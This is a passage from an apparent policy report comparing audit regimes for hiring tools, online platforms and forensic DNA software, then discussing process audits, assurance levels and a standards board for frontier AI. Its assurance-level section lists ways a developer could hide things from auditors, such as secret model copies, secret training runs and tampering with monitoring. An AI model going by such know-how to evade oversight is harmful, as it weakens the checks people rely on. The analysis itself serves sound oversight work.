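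For conventional systems with a clear purpose, a core with profiles seems the best of these approaches, because it lets people who understand the field decide how serious each kind of mistake is without making them rewrite the rules for auditors. It helps less with general-purpose models. Auditors working for the developers of these models would have to rely mainly on the core, since the profiles would apply only once someone used the model for a particular purpose.

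## How specific a standard should be: evidence from three audit regimes

Even a profile for a single field can be vague or precise. A committee writing one for hiring tools could tell auditors to "assess whether the tool treats applicants fairly", or to divide one group's selection rate by another's and publish the ratio to two decimal places.

Two auditors who follow the precise instruction with the same data should get the same number, so readers can compare tools and a regulator can check the arithmetic. But the number may not reflect harms the committee didn't think of, and a vendor can adjust its tool to score well. The vague instruction lets an auditor look for whatever is most likely to be wrong with a particular tool, but it also lets the auditor pick an easy test, which the client paying for the audit may prefer.

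Three sets of rules have produced audits that outsiders can read. New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring tools. The EU mostly lets the auditors of large online platforms choose their own tests. An American standard for forensic DNA software lists the topics a laboratory must cover but gives little detail on how.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect in July 2023. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or selects candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

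The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

**Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group**

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

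Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30, far below the 0.80 threshold in the federal hiring guidelines, and still comply. The published figure might help someone sue the employer under other discrimination laws.

The law's scope is much less precise than its formula. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

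- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including people's decisions.

Suppose two employers use the same program to score CVs. One gives the score a weight of 40%, and interviews and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 33%, interviews 34% and references 33%, so it doesn't. Applicants and others outside the company can't see these weights.

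### Counting the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

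This doesn't mean the other 95% broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

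One employer said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding them. Avoiding the tools could be a success if they were biased, but nobody can tell whether the human recruiters who replaced them are fairer, because the city's law doesn't require audits of human recruiters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

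The audits that employers did publish looked good. Of the 18 reports, 13 were different, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups.

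Employers have a financial reason to do this. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit could be evidence in it.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This can be consistent with the earlier result because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, and their 13 reports averaged about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.80 and these occur at random, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of including at least one.

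### What the formula left open

By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits. This happened mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The city's rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one large group, 45% of another, and six of the ten people in a very small group. The second large group's ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 if the auditor ignores the small group when looking for the highest rate, and 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 if the auditor includes it. Only the first ratio is above 0.80, although the tool's selections are the same in both cases.

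Missing data adds to the uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, its selection rate for women would be 40/150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, which is higher than the men's.

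Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.80 if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, which is unlikely. When they instead assumed that these applicants were distributed across groups like the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules also give auditors considerable freedom over which data to use. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. At least one audit used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, however biased the tool is.

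For tools that give scores, the formula can fail to detect a disparity in the employer's decisions. Suppose groups A and B have 500 applicants each, and 250 people in each group score above the median. Both impact ratios are 1, so an auditor who followed the rules exactly would report no disparity. But suppose the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. The ratio for interviews is then 6%/14% = 0.43.

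*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that even these detailed rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude data from particular periods if they disclose this. Local Law 144 therefore specifies one calculation but is fairly general about everything that goes into it. The calculation covers only selection rates, and other fairness measures can conflict with it.

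### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. That approach works better for overcharging than for hidden software, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved. According to Columbia News Service, the department had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

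The company blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the main figures. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, the city directed only three correctly. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they looked at the same companies.

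Both teams applied the same law to the same companies, so the law's wording can't fully explain the difference. But the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, says the department had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Those are also the cases in which the scope clause makes it hard to tell who is breaking the law.

The department may now enforce the law better. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff. More inspectors could catch employers that failed to publish a required audit, but they could do little about an employer that has set its weights at 33%, 34% and 33%.

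### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. The audit covers dozens of duties, from removing illegal content to assessing risks to democracy and children. Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

The European Commission's rules for these audits cover the auditor's independence and qualifications, and how to plan and report the work. Their only requirement for evidence is that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable. The auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, and rate the platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative.

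A platform could reasonably object to this level of assurance, because an auditor can hardly be confident that users have "meaningful control" over recommendations if nobody has defined the term. Accepting limited assurance would make the audits cheaper but wouldn't make the criterion any clearer.

Before the first audits came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, studied the DSA, companies' responses to official consultations and the growing audit industry. They worried that traditional audit firms would impose their standard methods and crowd out researchers' more ambitious tests. They also thought that subcontracting and tight deadlines could weaken the audits.

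*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four audit reports from the first round, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok, all under the ISAE 3000 standard. The paper compared how the auditors had tested compliance with three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
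|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | Tried to establish whether changing the setting worked throughout the period, but lacked evidence |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure | Accepted the age that users gave | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
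| Show no ads targeted with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories | Noted that the contract made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

These tests can give different results for the same platform. If a platform had a prominent switch for turning off personalised recommendations but the switch did nothing, the platform would pass the test EY used for Facebook and fail the one EY used for YouTube. EY did both audits, so the difference can't be due only to the habits of different firms. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although the two services have different users.

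The test of users' ages has a similar weakness. If a 13-year-old tells Instagram that she is 25, an auditor who relies on stated ages will count her as an adult. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" as a category, or use the word in an ad, might still reach people with diabetes by targeting people who watch videos about glucose monitors. The three tests for sensitive data might all miss this.

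### Conclusions that reward an easy test

YouTube, Facebook and Instagram received positive conclusions on these duties. TikTok received negative ones where KPMG wrote that it could not obtain sufficient evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. KPMG also issued a disclaimer on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission had already opened proceedings against TikTok.

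KPMG asked a harder question about TikTok, covering the whole period rather than a single moment, and was open about what it couldn't answer. A reader who compared only the audits' conclusions would therefore think that TikTok had performed worst. This gives other auditors a reason to ask easier questions.

The evidence for this is thin. Solarova and colleagues compared only four reports by two firms, and TikTok may have kept worse records. The platforms also published the reports without their confidential annexes, so EY may have measured YouTube's accuracy and left the figure out of the public version.

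The three ratings also make the problem worse because they don't distinguish a disclaimer from an adverse conclusion, as ISAE 3000 does. If an auditor rates both a lack of evidence and a serious breach as negative, readers have to study the details to find out whether the platform broke the rule or the auditor couldn't tell.

Auditors also rely on information from the platform, which may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gives users explanations would not have noticed that these were false.

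Solarova and colleagues suggest adding tests with simulated users. To check for profiling of minors, an auditor could create accounts for users aged 14 to 17 and users aged 18 to 25, with the same interests in both groups. The accounts would watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would count how many ads matched their interests. If the younger accounts didn't see significantly fewer matching ads, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

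This test is specific and doesn't rely on what the platform says about itself, but whether a platform passes depends too much on the number of accounts tested. With only a few accounts, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so a platform that obeys the law could fail. With thousands of accounts, a fall from 50% to 48% would be significant, so a platform that still profiles most minors could pass. A better test would probably compare the younger accounts with others of the same age that have no viewing history.

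Solarova and colleagues also mention the risk that auditors will be lenient because the platforms pay them. Nothing in the four reports shows that this happened. But it would be hard to detect under such general rules, since an auditor who chose an easy test to please a client could defend the choice as professional judgement. The DSA also allows some checks by people the platforms don't pay. As Terzis and colleagues explain, approved researchers can request data from the platforms to study the same risks.

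### Forensic DNA software

When police find DNA from several people on an object, a laboratory may use *probabilistic genotyping software* to work out whether a suspect's DNA is part of the mixture. An analyst enters data from the sample and from the suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed. The software produces a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if a stranger did instead. The ratio should be high for people whose DNA is in the mixture and below 1 for everyone else.

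The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs for analyzing DNA mixtures, reported in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it, and that laboratories worldwide had used it in over 690,000 cases. Before using such a program, a laboratory has to test it on samples from known contributors. The tests should show which kinds of sample the program analyzes reliably, such as mixtures of up to four people's DNA.

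Judges use the results to decide whether to admit evidence. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded DNA evidence because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, *Anderson*, the judge counted the software's compliance with published standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

One of those standards is ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. The American National Standards Institute approved it, and that approval requires an open, balanced, consensus-based process. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the laboratories' tests as audits and studies whether the standard makes them good audits.

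The researchers found five reports in a public database, all on versions of STRmix and dated from 2016 to 2024. They listed every sentence in ASB 018 that contains "shall" and interpreted each as leniently as they could. All five reports complied on this reading. The researchers then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what its writers wanted audits to achieve, and compared that with what the laboratories had done.

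The reports often fell short of those aims. For example, ASB 018 is meant to establish whether a laboratory's results are reliable in real cases, which depends on the analyst as well as the program. But the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the program the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. New York City's laboratory used its analysts' own estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some real contributors received ratios that wrongly excluded them.

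New York's report on another set of wrong results stated that a trained analyst would notice and correct the problem, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts do. At least one report, from Colorado, suggested that the software's developer had carried out some or all of the audit.

The laboratories mostly didn't say in advance what results would be acceptable. In Maryland, the program wrongly implicated people in up to 1.3% of tests and missed real contributors in up to 16%, and the report concluded that the program had performed "as expected". New York's 2016 report described some false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample.

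The number of samples varied widely too. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York, in its later audit, tested 40. Even if the program had handled every mixture correctly, the true failure rate on similar mixtures could have been as high as 16% with 17 samples and 7% with 40, at 95% confidence. Maryland used a single four-person sample to test whether the program gives consistent results when it analyses the same data repeatedly.

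ASB 018 allowed all this because it relies on vague verbs and leaves out steps.

| What ASB 018 tells laboratories to do | What was enough to comply | What would be more specific |
|---|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report some test of each | State acceptable results before testing |
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | See whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down | Measure how often analysts' estimates lead to wrong results |
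| Test samples that represent the laboratory's casework | Claim that the software is fit for purpose | Write down the range of casework first, then test all of it |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test two samples | Set a minimum, or make the laboratory justify its number |

Jin and colleagues want such a standard to specify more precisely who has to do each task, the minimum they have to do, and the steps that come before a required result. They think the standard could let each laboratory choose its own error rate, as long as the laboratory did so before the tests and an outsider could tell whether the program had met it.

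This would preserve some flexibility, but a laboratory could still choose a very lenient limit. Jin and colleagues therefore also want defence lawyers and others who don't run laboratories to help write the standard. Laboratories have reason to prefer rules that match what they already do. Three of the five reports predate ASB 018 and would have complied with it without any changes.

Jin and colleagues chose the most lenient reading of the standard, so their results show what it might permit, not what an accreditation body would accept. Only the Maryland report claimed to comply with ASB 018. The five reports are also a small sample of the hundred or so that probably exist, and some of their similarities come from a template that STRmix's developers supplied. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. But anyone can check their main point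 by reading the standard, which uses "consider" and "address", words that don't commit a laboratory to very much.

### Which failures came from the wording

To separate the causes, one can ask whether each failure would have happened under a perfectly worded text if nothing else had changed.

| Failure | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York employers can decide that the law doesn't cover their tools | Wording | The scope depends on weights that only the employer knows |
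| Employers keep bad audits private | Incentives and enforcement | The law clearly requires publication, but publishing invites lawsuits |
| The city found one problem and the state at least 17 | Enforcement | Both reviewed the same companies under the same law |
| Audits use random or incomplete data | Wording | The rules set no minimum quality for data |
| Auditors test the same DSA duty in different ways | Wording | The law and the audit rules don't define the test |
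| Platforms can favour lenient auditors | Independence | Platforms would still choose and pay them |
| Laboratories leave their analysts out of the tests | Wording | The standard permits it |
| A software company helps to audit its own product | Wording and independence | The standard doesn't forbid it, and the company wants a good result |

The wording of the standards seems to explain most of the failures in the DNA audits and many of those in the platform audits. In New York, wording only partly explains why so few employers have published an audit, because some had one and withheld it. These are judgements about the main cause rather than measurements, because the three regimes differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of wording.

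Which parts of a standard are specific matters more than how specific it is overall. In all three regimes, the most damaging gaps concerned what the audit covers, what data or samples the auditor uses, and what result would count as a failure. The results don't show that specific rules work better than general ones, or the reverse. Local Law 144 has an exact formula, but employers can avoid it and auditors can apply it to poor data. ASB 018 has a long list of requirements, but a laboratory can meet them with very little work.

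Filling those gaps has drawbacks. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid rules may not suit platforms that differ from one another and keep changing. A pass mark can also increase the temptation to cheat. If New York had required a ratio of at least 0.80, an employer with a result of 0.78 would have had even more reason to choose a different comparison group, pool its data with another company's, or decide that its tool was out of scope. A stricter criterion therefore needs stricter rules on scope and data, and someone to enforce them.

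Vague wording can also make enforcement impossible. A New York inspector can't penalise an employer for a missing audit without knowing how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Similarly, a judge can't exclude a DNA result for falling outside a laboratory's reliable range if the laboratory never established one.

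## Ways of writing standards that allow for these difficulties

Better wording only helps when somebody knows what the standard should require, and nobody can yet name the right error rate for every use of a chatbot, or a test of AI that will still be hard in three years. There are three main ideas for writing useful standards anyway: audit how a developer works, which changes more slowly than what it builds; state how much confidence each audit supports; and give a permanent body the job of keeping the rules up to date.

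### Auditing how a developer works

The main international process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC (2023) wrote it for any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. It requires an *AI management system*, which means the policies, roles and routines that an organisation uses to control its AI. To get a certificate, an organisation does roughly the following:

1. It decides which parts of its business and which AI systems to include.
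2. It assesses the risks of those systems and their possible effects on people.
3. It chooses controls to deal with the risks, and compares its choices with a list in the standard's Annex A.
4. It puts the controls into practice and keeps records.
5. It audits itself, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong.
6. An outside certifier checks that it has done all this.

According to Mohandas, Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation may leave some out if it explains why in a *Statement of Applicability*. Suppose the lender in the car-loan example leaves out the controls on suppliers. It buys its credit files and its model from other firms, so the certifier should reject almost any explanation. A lender that builds its own model from its own records might have a better case for leaving them out. Two certified lenders can therefore have quite different controls,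 and a customer can't tell this from the certificates alone.

Another annex lists sources of risk. According to the table of contents in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), they include complex environments, a lack of transparency and explainability, and problems in a system's life cycle. These also make AI hard to audit. But each organisation decides how much of each risk to accept.

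ISO/IEC 42006, a standard from July 2025, covers the work of certifiers, on which the value of a certificate depends. Certifiers of management systems in any field, from factory quality to information security, already follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI, which IEC (2025) expects to help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, links its specific criteria for certifiers' staff to the market being new. For example, a firm that has inspected factories for 20 years may have inspectors who don't know what to ask about training data.

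Process audits help most with the problem of change. Suppose again that a developer replaces its model every two months. An auditor who examines the release procedure, and then checks that the developer followed it each time, can draw a conclusion that applies to all six of the year's versions. Process audits also suit systems with different uses. A hospital and an email company need different error rates, but both can keep a list of known risks and who is dealing with each one. Much of the work also doesn't require interpreting a neural network, because the auditor mostly reads records and talks to staff.

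Manheim and colleagues make the stronger claim that some faults don't show up in the finished product. For example, somebody may have tampered with the training data in a way that nobody can detect in the final model. They compare AI with medicines, where inspectors have to oversee the whole process because they can't tell from the finished medicine whether it is safe and effective.

They also suggest a check that works without an agreed limit. Before training, the developer writes down how capable it expects the model to be. If it predicts a score of 40% on a test of hacking skills and the model scores 70%, the developer evidently doesn't understand its own training very well, whatever score would be acceptable. A developer could get around this by predicting high scores for everything, so an auditor would also have to count scores far below the prediction as misses.

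An auditor who looks only at the product may also pick the wrong one, a problem Brundage and colleagues call *portfolio blindness*. A developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal version with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's servers. Or it might protect the public service but leave the model's weights easy to steal, which would let a thief run the model without the safeguards. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft. An auditor who tested only the chatbot could mislead readers about the company even if the report described the chatbot accurately.

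### When a good process produces a harmful system

Suppose an employer's policy is to calculate its hiring tool's impact ratio every quarter, and a senior manager must approve the tool's continued use if the ratio is below 0.80. The ratio is 0.55 for four quarters in a row. Each time, the manager reads the figures, writes that the tool saves money, and approves it. The rejected applicants are no better off, but an auditor who checked only the process would find nothing wrong, because the records are complete and everyone followed the policy.

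A defender of process audits could reply that the manager has now signed four documents that a regulator or an applicant's lawyer could use. Fixed limits also cause problems. Manheim and colleagues expect companies to treat any numerical limit as a target and stay as close to it as they can if doing better costs money. They are probably right, but applicants would still prefer a tool that barely reached 0.80 to one that stayed at 0.55.

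A process standard can require a company to use limits set by an outside source, such as a regulator or a sector profile. The auditor would then check whether the company measured the right thing, compared the result with the limit and acted on it. This only works where an outside limit exists, so someone still has to choose the criteria.

The same problem arises when the auditee writes the rules it is checked against, as frontier developers will in Illinois. Manheim and colleagues compare this to a business setting its own accounting standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria instead of checking only the ones the company has picked. But two auditors may then choose differently, as auditors of online platforms in the EU did.

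Certification can also hide what the auditor found. Certifiers normally let a company correct serious faults before they issue a certificate, so customers learn only that the company eventually passed. Manheim and colleagues think auditors should report a safety failure even if the company fixes it during the audit, because a company that relies on its auditor to find dangerous faults has already failed to build a safe system. They would also be suspicious of a company with no record of its own staff catching failures.

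Writing the policies, keeping the records and carrying out the internal checks all take staff time. A large developer can hire a department to do this work, while a firm of ten people may have to take an engineer off the product. A less obvious risk is that customers may wrongly take a certificate for the management system as proof that the product works.

### Stating how much confidence an audit supports

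An auditor who has read the records still has to tell readers how much to rely on the result. Accountants use two levels of assurance for this. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs, which also indicate whether the auditor could catch a company that was lying. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could miss |
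|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with output probabilities; control over some filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
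| AAL-2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; interviews with staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
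| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Suppose a developer secretly keeps a copy of its model with the safeguards removed. At AAL-1, the auditor tests the versions the company provides and mostly believes what it says about the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor sees much more but still assumes the company isn't actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor checks how the company uses its computers. This should reveal a large secret training run, but a copy of an existing model needs far less computation and might escape notice. At AAL-4, several teams inspect the data centres without warning and offer rewards to employees who report unexplained computing.

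AAL-2 auditors also rerun a sample of the company's tests to check whether the company reported the results correctly. If the company ran 200 tests and misreported the results of ten, an auditor who reruns 20 at random has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If it misreported only one, the chance falls to 10%, and that one might be the test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A standard could require the auditor to rerun all the tests that the decision to release the model depended on, and to sample from the rest.

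Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought auditors could already do AAL-1 work and would be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

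The paper acknowledges that some professions wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit, but includes it because even a short outside test is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. That seems reasonable as long as the level appears beside the audit's conclusion. If it appears only in an appendix, most readers will probably see the word "audit" and assume a more thorough examination.

The levels deal fairly well with opacity. An auditor who has only black-box access can say so and sign a modest conclusion, instead of refusing the work or overstating the result. A standard can also use the levels to limit how long a conclusion stays valid, because Brundage and colleagues warn that AAL-1 conclusions go out of date quickly, while AAL-3 includes continuous monitoring.

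But the levels don't help with setting the criteria. An AAL-3 auditor could be almost certain that a developer had met a limit that was far too lenient. A high level also doesn't mean a good result, since an auditor can conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement might easily mistake it for a safety rating.

The levels also describe what the auditor sees and does, and nobody has measured how often auditors at each level are right. Tools that used a model's internals added little in the *AuditBench* experiments, so white-box access may add less confidence about a model's behaviour than the step from "moderate" to "high" suggests. AAL-3 probably helps more with detecting secret training runs, because the auditor needs records of the company's computing, and no test of the public model could replace them.

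Cost is a minor obstacle for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois, compared with 20% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. For a big developer, the greater burdens are the time its senior staff spend on the audit and the risk that confidential information will leak.

Independence may be the hardest part to arrange. AAL-3 requires someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit. Developers in Illinois and online platforms in the EU currently hire their own auditors, so their audits couldn't reach AAL-3 however much access the companies gave. Even AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, and Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that somebody set up an accreditation programme.

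### A permanent board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues argue for a permanent board because AI quickly outgrows standards. ChatGPT, for example, moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within a year, then gained the ability to interpret and create images. A standard that suited the first version would have been badly inadequate for the last. If no group is responsible for updating standards, old ones stay in circulation beside new ones. Companies then face overlapping requirements, and readers can't be sure which ones matter.

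One proposed model for an AI Audit Standards Board is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American companies and gives guidance when new questions come up. Another is the US workplace safety regulator, which writes letters explaining how its requirements apply to new cases. A similar letter could have settled which groups may serve as the comparison in New York City's hiring audits.

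The board would rely mainly on principles and add rules to set minimum requirements. For example, a principle might be that developers should be open about their safety measures, while a rule might require them to publish a list of those measures before each release. If someone invents a better safeguard, the principle applies to it immediately, but the board may have to revise the rule. Manheim and colleagues cite research in which principles led to better audits than detailed rules did. Principles can be too broad, though. In audits of forensic DNA software, laboratories met broadly worded requirements with very little work. Manheim and colleagues expect standards to need both principles and rules, and want the board to adapt the rules when they don't fit a case.

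A board could also give auditors more bargaining power with companies. Auditors often have to sign confidentiality agreements, and Manheim and colleagues accept this in return for better access to engineers and scientists. But they want the agreements to be public, so that readers know what the auditor may not say. A single auditor can hardly insist on this, since the company can hire someone more accommodating. If the board required it in every recognised audit, the company could not avoid it by switching to another recognised auditor.

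Someone also has to check whether auditors follow the rules. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The state's review of how New York City enforced its hiring law shows why a second review is useful.

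Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers, or for evaluators who need the developers' permission and often their money. Manheim and colleagues warn that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could leave companies in control of the standards. Yet they want developers to have an active role in a standards board, because companies are more likely to accept rules they helped write. They concede that a board would not solve regulatory capture by itself, but expect that progress, or the lack of it, will be easier to see if the board works openly. For that to help, the board would have to publish its drafts, its votes and its members' employers.

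A permanent board doesn't have to start from nothing each time, but it is still slow because it has to consult people. The American accounting board took about ten years to replace its rules on leases. Even if an AI board needed only six months for a revision, a developer that releases a model every two months would release three in that time. The board could issue temporary guidance within weeks and consult afterwards, although mistakes would then be more likely. Relying on principles should also reduce how often it has to act.

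According to Manheim and colleagues, the professional bodies that set rules for doctors and engineers don't know the risks specific to AI, and AI researchers rarely know how a hospital ward works. Manheim and colleagues suggest working groups for particular applications, which could also write the sector profiles. But each group would need at least one AI specialist, and developers, auditors and regulators are already looking for the same people.

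The board would also need steady funding. If developers paid it voluntarily, they could threaten to stop when they disliked a decision. A compulsory levy on all of them would be safer, but only a government could impose one. So a board set up by the industry alone would probably start sooner but be easier for developers to control.

### Registers, licences and certificates

Governments have mostly begun with the narrower question of who may audit. California's new register, under AB 1405, lets customers look up an auditor and gives the state a list of people to hold to its rules. Being listed doesn't prove that an auditor can find a hidden fault in a model. The state's other new law, SB 813, comes closer to creating a standards board because it has working groups on safety standards. But its scheme for verifiers is voluntary, so developers with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

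Licensing would be stricter, because nobody could sell audits without a licence. Virginia is studying that option. But a state would have to decide what auditors must know, which the profession has not yet agreed on. A demanding exam could also shrink the supply of auditors just as developers in Illinois begin to need them. The UK government planned a gentler start in its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need.

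At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It is a discussion draft from June 2026, which lawmakers circulate for comment, so it has no legal force.

OpenAI would prefer the federal government to take a large role. It argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no private company can match. This is a good reason to involve the government in the most sensitive tests, and Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-4 audits to need its involvement. OpenAI has its own interest here, since one federal framework would probably be cheaper to follow than a different law in each state.

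Civil society groups tend to support outside audits but worry about what auditors can measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes two benefits of outside assessment, fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It also warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. The group campaigns for digital rights, so it has a stake in stronger oversight, though not in selling audits. The difficulty of building reliable tests limits what any licence can achieve, because a state can check that an auditor knows the available tests without making those tests any better.

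The private market has moved faster. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures such agents. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer it together with a SOC 2 examination. The SOC 2 examination covers the vendor's controls, and AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter.

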